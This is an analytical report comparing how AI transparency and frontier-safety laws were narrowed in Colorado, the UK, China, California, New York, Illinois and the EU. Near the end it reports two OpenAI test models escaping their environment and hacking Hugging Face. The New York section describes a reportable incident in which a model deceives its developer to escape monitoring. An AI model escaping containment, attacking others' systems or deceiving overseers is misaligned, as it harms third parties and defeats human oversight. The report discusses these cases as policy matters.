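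Legislators modelled the act on a Connecticut bill and approved it on the last day of their session, a day after a veto threat had in effect killed the Connecticut version, according to MultiState. Technology companies and trade groups urged Governor Jared Polis, a former tech entrepreneur, to veto it. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported that he signed it "with reservations" and asked industry leaders and others to "fine tune the provisions" before the law took effect in February 2026. Every duty remained in place, but opponents had two more legislative sessions in which to seek changes.

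Attempts to amend Colorado's AI act failed in the regular session of 2025 and again in a special session that Governor Polis had called partly for this purpose, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. Legislators only postponed the act's start date to 30 June 2026.

Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the act in federal court. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce it for the time being (Skadden, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026), and the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, so the 2024 explanation duty never applied to any decision. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the lawsuit delays it.

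The replacement law kept more of the disclosure to individuals than of the reporting to the state. EPIC, a privacy group that preferred the original, reports that companies must still make disclosures to people who have been the subject of a consequential decision, and that these people can correct inaccurate personal information if the decision goes against them. The new law drops impact assessments, risk management programmes, reports to the attorney general and the duty of care to avoid discrimination. An applicant may therefore still learn that software helped reject her, but the attorney general no longer receives reports that might have revealed a pattern across thousands of applicants.

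Colorado also changed the law's scope. SB 24-205 applied when a system was a "substantial factor" in a decision. Its successor applies when automated technology "materially influence[s]" one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). How much narrower the new test is may depend on rules clarifying the disclosure duties, which the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026). Such rules can remove much of a law's coverage, as New York City's three-part test did.

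Lawyers disagree about what caused the rewrite. Skadden thinks it was probably a response to the lawsuit and to a December 2025 presidential order against state AI laws. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces it to a bipartisan committee set up amid wider worries about overregulation, and cites the EU's agreement to delay its own AI Act as one sign of those worries. The EU reached that agreement in the same month Polis signed the bill, so it can hardly have prompted the committee. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* emphasises several years of negotiation between consumer advocates and businesses, which feared high costs and warned that technology companies would avoid the state.

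The dates support Taft's account. Polis had doubts in 2024, and legislators were trying to amend the act before the presidential order was issued or the lawsuit was filed. Outside pressure probably helped to break the deadlock. Even the act's sponsor, Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, later changed his view, telling CBS News (2026) that the act "was pretty aggressive" and that he was "maybe a little bit ahead" of his time.

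### The United Kingdom: five defeats and a report

The British dispute was about training data, which the EU had already dealt with by requiring developers to publish a summary of it. The government's Data (Use and Access) Bill contained no such duty. Beeban Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, proposed adding one so that writers, artists and musicians could find out whether AI companies had used their work. The Lords agreed, but the government removed her changes in a Commons committee in March 2025, according to Decision Marketing's *Peers stand firm as data reforms ‘ping pong’ continues*.

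On 12 May the Lords voted by 272 to 125 to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted materials they had used (The DPO Centre, *House of Lords push back on DUA Bill amendments*, 2025). The Commons removed this duty. The Lords restored a version of it by 287 to 118 (PYMNTS), but the Commons removed that too. On 2 June the Lords passed another version by 242 to 116 (PYMNTS, *UK Government Again Fails to Advance Data Bill in Parliament*, 2025). The government was defeated five times in a row before the Lords gave way on 11 June.

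Ministers argued mainly about timing. They had held a consultation on AI and copyright and wanted to deal with the subject separately, and they promised to address data transparency in later legislation. The Commons could also reject the amendment on procedural grounds. On 22 May its chair announced that the Lords' latest amendment engaged "financial privilege", according to the record on Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). Financial privilege is the Commons' traditional control over public money. When the Commons rejects an amendment on that ground, the Lords by convention do not insist on the same text. Enforcing a disclosure duty would presumably have cost a regulator money, as would enforcing almost any new duty.

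Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also objected to the amendment's substance, saying it would force developers to disclose every individual work they had used, as quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *Lords amend DUAB to require transparency in relation to AI models*. If so, the amendment went far beyond the EU's template, which does not require a list of works. The objection is weaker against the version debated on 22 May. Its heading, a "requirement to make provision" on transparency, suggests that ministers would have written the details and could have made them less burdensome.

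The Lords had also changed their demands by June, when their amendment included a ministerial statement to the Commons. The Commons rejected even that as "unnecessary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). Ministers offered to deliver their promised reports within nine months instead of 12 and to make a progress statement (Privacy Laws & Business' *Parliamentary ping-pong on DUAB continues*). The final law requires the government to produce an economic impact assessment within nine months of its passing (Hogan Lovells' *UK Data Use and Access Bill copyright clauses finally agreed*, 2025), so the deadline fell in March 2026. A reporting duty on the government had replaced the proposed disclosure duty on AI companies, and a novelist gained no right to learn whether a developer had trained a model on her books.

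### China: a regulator revises its own draft

On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI for comment. It issued the final version with six other government bodies in July, and the measures took effect on 15 August.

Neither the draft nor the final text gave the public a right to information about training data. Article 17 of the draft required providers to supply details when the authorities asked, including the source, size, type and quality of the training data, the rules for human labelling, and the size and type of the labelled data. Article 19 of the final text ties the duty to official inspections. It keeps the source, size and type of the training data and the labelling rules, but omits the data's quality and the amount of labelled data. It also requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential.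 The cut is small compared with what happened in Colorado or Britain, and the authorities can still demand "necessary" technical and data support.

Providers gained more from changes to the duties underlying the disclosure. The draft made them responsible for the legality of their data sources, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, so a provider describing its sources to the regulator might have been supplying evidence against itself. The final text still requires lawful sources but, according to Longterm Wiki's summary, dropped strict liability for them. The regulators also removed a requirement to verify users' real names and a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced illegal content, according to Inside Privacy's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures*. They added some duties,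 such as signing service agreements with registered users.

The law firm Han Kun (2023) attributes the revisions to public feedback and finds more tolerance for immature services and more emphasis on innovation. Another explanation is that more agencies signed the final measures. The internet regulator issued the draft alone. The state planning commission and the ministries of education, science and industry also signed the final version, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2023). Guarini Global's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* observes that the internet regulator's role had become less prominent. Several of these agencies are responsible for promoting technology and growth. No legislature bargained over the measures, but the ministries may well have done so, and none published its position as EU governments did in the GDPR footnotes.

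### Four procedures compared

| Law | Who narrowed the duty, and when | Main loss | Reason offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | City agency, in a rule after enactment | Audits and notices for tools that do not outweigh other criteria | "Greater focus" |
| Colorado | Legislature and governor, after enactment but before the start date | Impact assessments and reports to the attorney general | Cost, companies leaving the state |
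| United Kingdom | House of Commons, before enactment | The whole duty to disclose training data | Separate legislation to follow |
| China | Regulators, between draft and final text | Some details of training data, liability for its sources | Public feedback, innovation |

Transparency duties can evidently shrink without a trilogue or secrecy. The British government removed its duty in open debate, with every vote on record. These four laws are not a random sample, so we cannot use them to estimate how often this happens. But in all four places the stronger text was public before officials cut it, and they defended the cuts by citing focus, cost, innovation or timing. The table includes no case where they argued that disclosure was technically impossible.

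The procedures differ most in how easily an outsider can find out who made a cut and why. Britain's parliamentary record shows both. In New York City, the department published each draft and summarised the comments, but did not link any change to the people who had requested it. Colorado's governor stated his doubts on the day he signed, while in China only the two texts are available. The cuts also took information from different people. The AI Act's negotiators took information about general-purpose models away from the public and gave much of it to a regulator, whereas Colorado kept disclosures to individuals and ended reports to the attorney general.

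## California, New York and Illinois, 2024 to 2026: frontier model laws

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The laws address catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, rather than unfair decisions about jobs or loans. They mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. California's law, SB 53, came first, in September 2025, and the other two states copied much of it. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a much stronger California bill a year earlier.

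### SB 1047 and the veto of 2024

The vetoed bill, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 calculations. It would have imposed safety requirements as well as disclosure. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (September 2025), developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and withhold it from release if it posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked their compliance. The public would have received redacted records, and the attorney general could have demanded the full ones. A developer whose model caused serious harm could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

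The bill drew 165 industry opponents, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He wrote that it could give people "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models, while smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on more evidence about what models can do. His stated objections did not concern disclosure, and he agreed that developers should adopt safety protocols. He then appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting, independent evaluation and whistleblower protection.

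### SB 53 in July 2025

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster when the Senate passed it 37–0. On 9 July 2025 he added disclosure duties based on the experts' report, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. He left out SB 1047's release ban, its shutdown requirement and liability for the harm a model causes. He stressed the liability change when he announced the amendments, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

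The disclosure duties were demanding. In an analysis of 16 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists what a large developer would have had to publish:

- a safety plan describing "in specific detail" how it tests for catastrophic risks and reduces them
- a report on each new model with the results of its risk assessments
- its reasons for releasing a model, if the release would pose a catastrophic risk
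- its assessments of risks from models that it uses only internally.

Developers would also have had to report critical safety incidents to the attorney general within 15 days.

The committee then amended the bill, mostly to strengthen it. It added a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent threats and yearly independent audits, which would begin in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. It also exempted developers with annual revenue below $100 million.

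### The cuts of September 2025

Legislators rewrote SB 53 in amendments dated 5 September, a week before the final votes. The table compares the bill after the July amendments with the September version, which became law. A model's weights are the parameters that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model.

| Duty | SB 53 in the summer of 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Describes testing and safeguards "in specific detail" | Describes how the developer "approaches" them |
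| Report on each new model | Results of risk assessments | Summaries |
| Risks from internal use | Published | Confidential summary to the state |
| Stolen weights | Reportable | Reportable if the theft leads to death or injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable after death, injury or damage to property rights | Reportable after death or injury |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
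| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Revenue threshold for the full duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |

The narrower definition of an incident does the most to reduce the state's ability to act in time. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the summer text would have required the developer to report the theft within 15 days. The enacted law requires no report until the theft leads to a death or an injury. A thief needs time to do harm with a stolen model, so a report made only after the harm is of little use as a warning.

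The summer text covered models that could help people carry out a cyberattack, while the enacted definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only if a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The summer text also let the attorney general update by regulation which developers the law covers. Under the enacted law, the state's technology department may only recommend changes to the legislature.

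Some changes strengthened the obligations. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured in the July text to more than 50. Developers with little revenue, which the July committee had exempted, must report incidents if their models exceed the computing threshold. They must also publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses.

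The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

### Who asked for the cuts

The committee's September analysis attributes the cuts to "opposition concerns" without linking each one to a specific request. It reprints part of a joint letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two trade associations, CCIA and TechNet, welcomed two of the changes: less detail in safety plans and the use of summaries in reports on new models. The letter shows that these industry groups wanted both changes, but it does not prove that they proposed them.

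The same groups called a $1 million fine excessive for a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct violations. They also objected to regular reports on internal use and to having to justify each redaction. The enacted law kept the fine, the reports and the justifications, and did not add the 60-day correction period.

The revenue threshold went against what the groups had argued for. They wanted the law to cover small developers of dangerous models too, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. OpenAI wanted smaller developers exempted from duplicative state rules, according to its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*. The letter itself, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked California to treat companies that follow federal or international frameworks as complying with state law. OpenAI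 got a small part of this, because California may let developers report incidents under equivalent federal rules.

Less is documented about the whistleblower restrictions. The San Francisco Public Press investigated and found that they entered the bill between 2 and 5 September. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his spokesperson said the office was unable to answer. The Senate released letters that opponents had sent to committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption that allows it to withhold them.

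The best evidence comes from Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, who told the newspaper that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about insiders who might reveal proprietary information. Gandhi took that concern seriously. Wiener's staff acknowledged talks with TechNet before the vote and "technical assistance" from the AI developer Anthropic, but neither admission shows who proposed the restrictions.

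The most damaging omission from SB 53's whistleblower protections is contractors. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that AI companies often hire contractors for adversarial testing, and that California's general whistleblower law does not cover them either. The people best placed to notice a dangerous flaw may therefore risk their contracts by reporting it. Newsom's experts had recommended protecting contractors.

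According to the committee's analysis, however, a safety employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk before any harm has occurred. This covers only safety employees and very large dangers, but the San Francisco Public Press still goes too far in describing the law as protecting employees almost only after harm has occurred.

### New York's RAISE Act: the bill of June 2025

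In June 2025, while California was still working on SB 53, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes. Bores said in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* that companies were not living up to the safety commitments they had made to the White House in 2023.

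The bill went further than SB 53. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It required them to publish safety plans and set a standard for the plans' quality, since each plan had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk if they worked. It also covered distilled models, which a developer trains on the output of a larger model to get similar abilities with much less computing power. Without such a rule, a developer can stay below a computing threshold by copying the abilities of a model above it, as DeepSeek reportedly did.

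Governor Kathy Hochul had until 20 December to sign or veto the bill. Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that earlier that month Hochul sent back a version that replaced the whole text with that of SB 53, nearly word for word. A source told Lapowsky that the message to legislators was "Take it or leave it."

On 19 December 2025, Governor Hochul signed the bill as the legislature had passed it, but only because its sponsors had already agreed with her on chapter amendments that would replace most of it with weaker provisions. She signed those amendments on 27 March 2026.

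| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Governor's proposal, December 2025 | Deal of December 2025, enacted in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of dangerous models | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| Safety plan | Protections that would reduce the risk, in detail | How the developer "approaches" risks | How the developer handles risks, in detail |
| Reportable incident | Evidence of increased risk of harm | Usually only actual harm | Usually only actual harm |
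| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Distilled models | Covered | Covered only above the computing threshold | Covered only above the computing threshold |
| Developers with full duties | Over $100 million spent on computing power | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### What New York's legislators won back

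The 72-hour reporting deadline was the legislators' clearest success. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the 72 hours start when a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred, whereas Hochul's proposal required a report only once an incident had definitely occurred. The difference matters because a company can take weeks to establish what its model did.

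Legislators recovered the 72-hour reporting deadline, but the amended act uses California's definition of an incident, which covers fewer events than the June bill did. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A developer whose model weights were stolen would have to report within 72 hours of having reason to believe that the theft had led to a death or injury, but the theft alone would not require a report. Under the June bill, evidence that the theft had increased the risk of harm would have been enough.

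The wording on safety plans is a smaller gain. A developer can describe its "approach" to a risk in generalities, but it is harder to explain in detail how it handles the risk without naming actual measures. The June bill also required those measures to be adequate, whereas a developer can now comply by accurately describing weak ones.

The amendments weakened the release ban in a similar way. The amended act requires large developers to follow their own safety plans, so a company can be fined for releasing a model that fails certain tests only if it had promised not to. Otherwise, it can release the model and publish a summary of the test results.

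Legislators also obtained a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services to supervise developers. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the office can write rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, which California's agency cannot do. It could later restore some of what the amendments removed, but an agency with such powers can also narrow a duty, as happened with New York City's hiring law.

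The amended act adds several disclosure duties to the June bill. Developers must publish a report on each new model, and large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Both duties came from SB 53. Large developers must also tell the state who owns them and pay towards the cost of supervision, neither of which California requires. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 victims to 50, the same as California's. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* adds that the June bill had counted a harm only if it was a probable consequence of what the developer did and nobody could reasonably have prevented it. The amendments dropped these conditions.

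Cooley also says the amendments removed yearly audits and whistleblower protections. Lapowsky, Route Fifty and the Future of Privacy Forum mention neither in their accounts of what changed, so Cooley may be describing an earlier version of the bill.

### Lobbying in New York

Hochul wrote in her approval memorandum that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The criticism has some merit where the June bill used words such as "unreasonable" and "appropriately", which the attorney general and the courts would have had to interpret. But it does not explain why the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, since both amounts are equally specific, or why distilled models were no longer covered.

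The changes resemble what AI companies had asked for. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reports that they had urged the governor to bring the bill closer to SB 53. Other opponents, including the trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, wanted a veto. The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in New York in 2025. Transformer found that this included nearly $60,000 for Google ads against the RAISE Act, and that the ads appeared more than six million times.

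A larger threat came from Leading the Future, a political fund financed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In the week of Hochul's proposal, it began running advertisements against Bores, then a candidate for Congress. One of Lapowsky's sources, who disliked the result, guessed from a "gut reaction" that the fund had scared Hochul. But Bores had also recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Her spokesperson said that donations had no effect on her decisions.

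Hochul's proposal also differed from what some of the lobbyists wanted. Tech:NYC, the local industry association, had told legislators that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, according to Lapowsky's sources. Hochul didn't keep that wording, as she probably would have if she had simply been following the local industry. Copying SB 53 had other advantages for her. It spared companies a second set of rules, and another Democratic governor had already signed the finished text.

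### Illinois restores the audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must publish their safety plans and, as in New York, report incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fines, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, also match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

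The main difference is that Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). In California and New York, the public mostly has to take a developer's word that it follows its own safety plan. An auditor can look inside the company, but a compliance audit does not show whether the plan is any good.

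California had removed a similar audit requirement ten months earlier. Its audits would have started in 2030, while those in Illinois begin on 1 January 2028. Since the same few companies sell their models in all three states, an audit for Illinois will cover much of the conduct that California's audits would have covered.

Illinois also requires stronger internal channels for employees who report problems. However, it reserves AI regulation to the state, so cities such as Chicago cannot add disclosure duties. SB 53 likewise prevents local governments in California from regulating frontier models.

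Dougherty (2026) reported legislators' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Michigan and Massachusetts have considered bills that also centre on published safety plans, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The wording California chose in September 2025 has therefore affected far more people than Californians. Other states got a workable model, but also a definition of an incident that usually requires someone to have been hurt.

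### Did narrowing make the laws possible?

Supporters of the smaller bills can argue that SB 1047 gave the public nothing, whereas SB 53 has required developers to publish safety plans since January 2026. Anthropic noted in its letter supporting SB 53 that companies had been publishing such documents voluntarily and could have cut back when competition grew. Making the practice compulsory is worthwhile even if SB 53 asks for little that is new.

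The veto is good evidence that the first and largest reduction was necessary for enactment. Newsom probably vetoed SB 1047 because of its release ban, shutdown requirement and liability, since he signed SB 53 after Wiener had removed them. His stated reason was that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but SB 53 has the same computing threshold and, for most of its duties, adds a revenue threshold that excludes even more developers. If size had been his main concern, he should have liked SB 53 less.

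It is much weaker evidence for the cuts of September 2025. By July the bill had already lost everything beyond disclosure except whistleblower protection. There is no public sign that Newsom would have vetoed it over audits starting in 2030 or reports of stolen weights. The cuts may have won over Anthropic, whose letter describes confidential summaries on internal use, a feature of the September text. But TechNet, CCIA and the Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. The bill passed the Assembly by more than eight votes to one, which suggests it could have lost some support and still passed.

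New York and Illinois give further reasons for doubt. The sponsors of New York's bill were told, in effect, that they could get no more than SB 53. By refusing, they got a shorter deadline, higher fines for repeat violations and a regulator with real powers. Illinois's Senate passed a bill with compulsory audits by 52 votes to 5, according to *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements* (2026), and the governor signed it. Illinois had the advantage of acting after two states had shown that such laws did not drive developers away. California's legislators could not have known this in 2025, so their caution was more reasonable than it looks now.

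Opponents of stronger regulation can also present a narrow law as the natural limit. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that SB 53 had been meant as a floor for regulation but had suddenly become the ceiling.

### OpenAI's request of August 2026

In July 2026, two OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their test environment and hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, but according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California's law did not require a report because the incident did not meet its threshold. Wiener said Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

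The summer text of SB 53 might have covered a loss of control that led to a break-in. It counted a loss of control as an incident if it damaged "rights in money or property", and a company that has to investigate and repair a break-in could plausibly claim such damage. The enacted law requires death or injury. Lawyers could have argued about the earlier wording, but OpenAI would at least have had to consider whether it applied.

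On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve security throughout development. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. The company defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition fits what had happened at Hugging Face, but it would not cover a model that escaped and was caught before it reached anyone else's systems, or the theft of OpenAI's own weights.

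Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, saw a possible commercial motive. He argued in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that expensive monitoring could protect established companies from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the safeguards might also be necessary. OpenAI had made much the same point in 2025, when it wrote that large firms could absorb compliance costs and "early-stage teams often cannot". Start-ups would be exempt from the new duties if those duties, like most of SB 53, applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

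The request came ten days before the end of California's legislative session, leaving little time to amend the law. The measures that followed in September dealt with outside assessment instead of incident reports. CIO Dive reported that Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system of independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. OpenAI had backed bills on both subjects, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

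Assessments under SB 813 are voluntary, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. California had cut compulsory audits from SB 53 a year earlier, after postponing them to 2030 because there were too few auditors. The state now has a way to approve auditors but still does not require frontier developers to hire one.

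## The EU Digital Omnibus, 2025 to 2026: reopening enacted duties

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data, privacy, cybersecurity and AI. It reopened transparency duties that Parliament and the Council had enacted, including duties in the AI Act that did not yet apply. It also reopened the GDPR's rules on automated decisions and access to personal data, in which the CJEU had found a right to an explanation nine months earlier in *Dun & Bradstreet*. The Commission presented the package as a way to cut companies' compliance costs, saving €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

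The enacted AI Act is a firmer baseline than any draft for measuring how far obligations were narrowed, because both Parliament and the Council had approved it. In the Omnibus, the Commission had reason to propose more cuts than it expected to get, so some of the cuts it later lost may have been bargaining material.

### Four duties in the AI Act

The institutions split the AI amendments from the rest of the package and hurried them through, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They wanted new deadlines in place before 2 August 2026, when most duties for high-risk systems were due to start. The member states' ambassadors approved the Council's negotiating mandate on 13 March. Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act* reported that the mandate "puts the brakes on the Commission's ambitions". The negotiators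 reached a deal on 6 May, and Regulation 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start.

Outsiders can follow this negotiation more easily than the one on the GDPR. A Council of the European Union table dated 8 May 2026, available on the website of the Bavarian business association vbw, shows the draft agreement beside the three institutions' texts. Before releasing its GDPR table in 2015, the Council deleted the entries in the draft agreement column.

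| Duty | AI Act, 2024 | Commission | Council | Parliament | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of duties for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | When standards are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Start of duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | When standards are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
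| Registration of listed systems that providers judge not high-risk | Required | Dropped | Required | Required | Required, with less detail |
| Machine-readable marks on output of older generative systems | From 2 August 2026 | Six months later | Six months later | Three months later | Four months later |
| AI literacy of staff | Companies must try to ensure "a sufficient level" | Authorities encourage companies | Authorities encourage companies | Companies must support its improvement | Companies must support its development |

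All of these duties are weaker in the final text than in the 2024 Act. But the last three are stronger than the Commission proposed, because Parliament and the Council restored part of what it had wanted to cut. Trilogues therefore do not always weaken the duties in a proposal.

### Delay as a form of narrowing

The Commission proposed that the high-risk duties start after it had confirmed that standards and other support were available. Companies would then have had six months to comply for the uses listed in Annex III and 12 months for regulated products. December 2027 and August 2028 were the latest possible start dates. Parliament and the Council made them the fixed start dates, which gives companies certainty but prevents the duties from starting sooner if the standards are ready early.

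The official reason for the delay is that technical standards were late, as were the national bodies that would supervise and certify systems, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. This reason appears in recital 2, which is the same in all four columns of the trilogue table. It is a good argument for postponing the duties on testing and documentation. Providers use standards to work out how to meet those duties, and a small company without standards would have to guess.

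The lack of technical standards is a poor argument for postponing every duty in the same chapter. An employer needs no technical standard to tell a job applicant that it uses a high-risk system, yet the delay covers both that notice and the impact assessments that public bodies, banks and some insurers must carry out. The legislators could have postponed the technical requirements and kept the August 2026 start date for the notices.

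Article 86, the right to an explanation, has formally applied since 2 August 2026. As White & Case points out, the delay is limited to Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

A rejected applicant will find it hard to use the Article 86 right to an explanation before December 2027. The employer does not yet have to tell her about the software, and the software's provider does not yet have to supply instructions that would help the employer explain a score. The rules that define high-risk systems are also in Chapter III and do not apply yet, so an employer could argue that no system is legally high-risk and that Article 86 therefore covers nothing. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, but she might have to go to court to settle the question.

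Some systems may never have to comply. The 2024 Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2030. The Commission proposed moving the cut-off for this exemption to the new start date. Hiring software first sold to private employers in November 2027 would have had to comply immediately under the original timetable, but under the proposal it would be exempt unless its design later changed significantly.

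A postponed duty is also easier to repeal than one people already rely on, as Colorado's AI Act showed. The EU's high-risk duties will now not apply for another year, which leaves them easier to repeal during that time.

### Registration of exempted systems

The Commission's proposal would have exempted providers from entering a listed system in the EU database if they judged it not to be high-risk. They would only have had to document that assessment and show it to the authorities on request.

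In a joint opinion of January 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed dropping registration. They warned that the change would reduce accountability and encourage providers to claim the exemption without good reason.

It is less clear who saved the registration duty. The law firm briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* credits both Parliament and the Council. In the trilogue table, only Parliament deleted the Commission's change to Article 6(4), which refers to registration. The Council's column repeats the Commission's wording. Both sources can be right if the Council restored the duty in Article 49, which sets out the registration rules, but left the cross-reference out of Article 6(4). The final agreement followed Parliament and left Article 6(4) as it was in 2024.

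### Marks on AI-generated content

Generative systems placed on the market since 2 August 2026 have had to mark their output from the start. For older systems, the Commission and the Council wanted a grace period until February 2027, Parliament wanted it to end in November 2026, and the negotiators settled on 2 December 2026.

The grace period has already ended. It was the mildest of the delays because it lasted four months, applied only to older systems, and let the other duties in Article 50, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot, start on time. But a generative system can produce a great deal of unmarked content in four months, and the law does not require anyone to mark it retroactively.

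### AI literacy

Article 4 of the AI Act covers what a company's own staff know about AI. It is not itself a transparency duty, but it affects transparency because a recruiter who does not understand an AI system's score cannot explain it to an applicant. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the 2024 text with the new one. The 2024 text required companies to ensure sufficient AI literacy "to their best extent".

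The Commission argued that a single training rule for all companies was ineffective and burdened small firms in particular. It proposed that the Commission and the member states only encourage companies to train their staff, so a company that trained nobody would break no rule. The Council accepted this with small changes. Parliament changed the provision back into a duty on companies, and the final text nearly matches Parliament's wording.

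Companies must now "support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. An employer that offers its recruiters a short course can probably comply even if the recruiters learn little. The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply.

### Changes made in the negotiations

The negotiators also made changes that were not in the Commission's proposal, and one of them strengthened disclosure between businesses. If a company buys a general text-analysis tool and adapts it to rank job applicants, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, but the original maker knows much more about the tool. The 2024 Act already required the maker to supply the necessary information. According to the trilogue table, the new Article 25(2) specifies that this includes technical documentation and known limitations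 and failure modes. Parliament had proposed most of this wording. The maker is still exempt if it has clearly stated that its tool should not be turned into a high-risk system.

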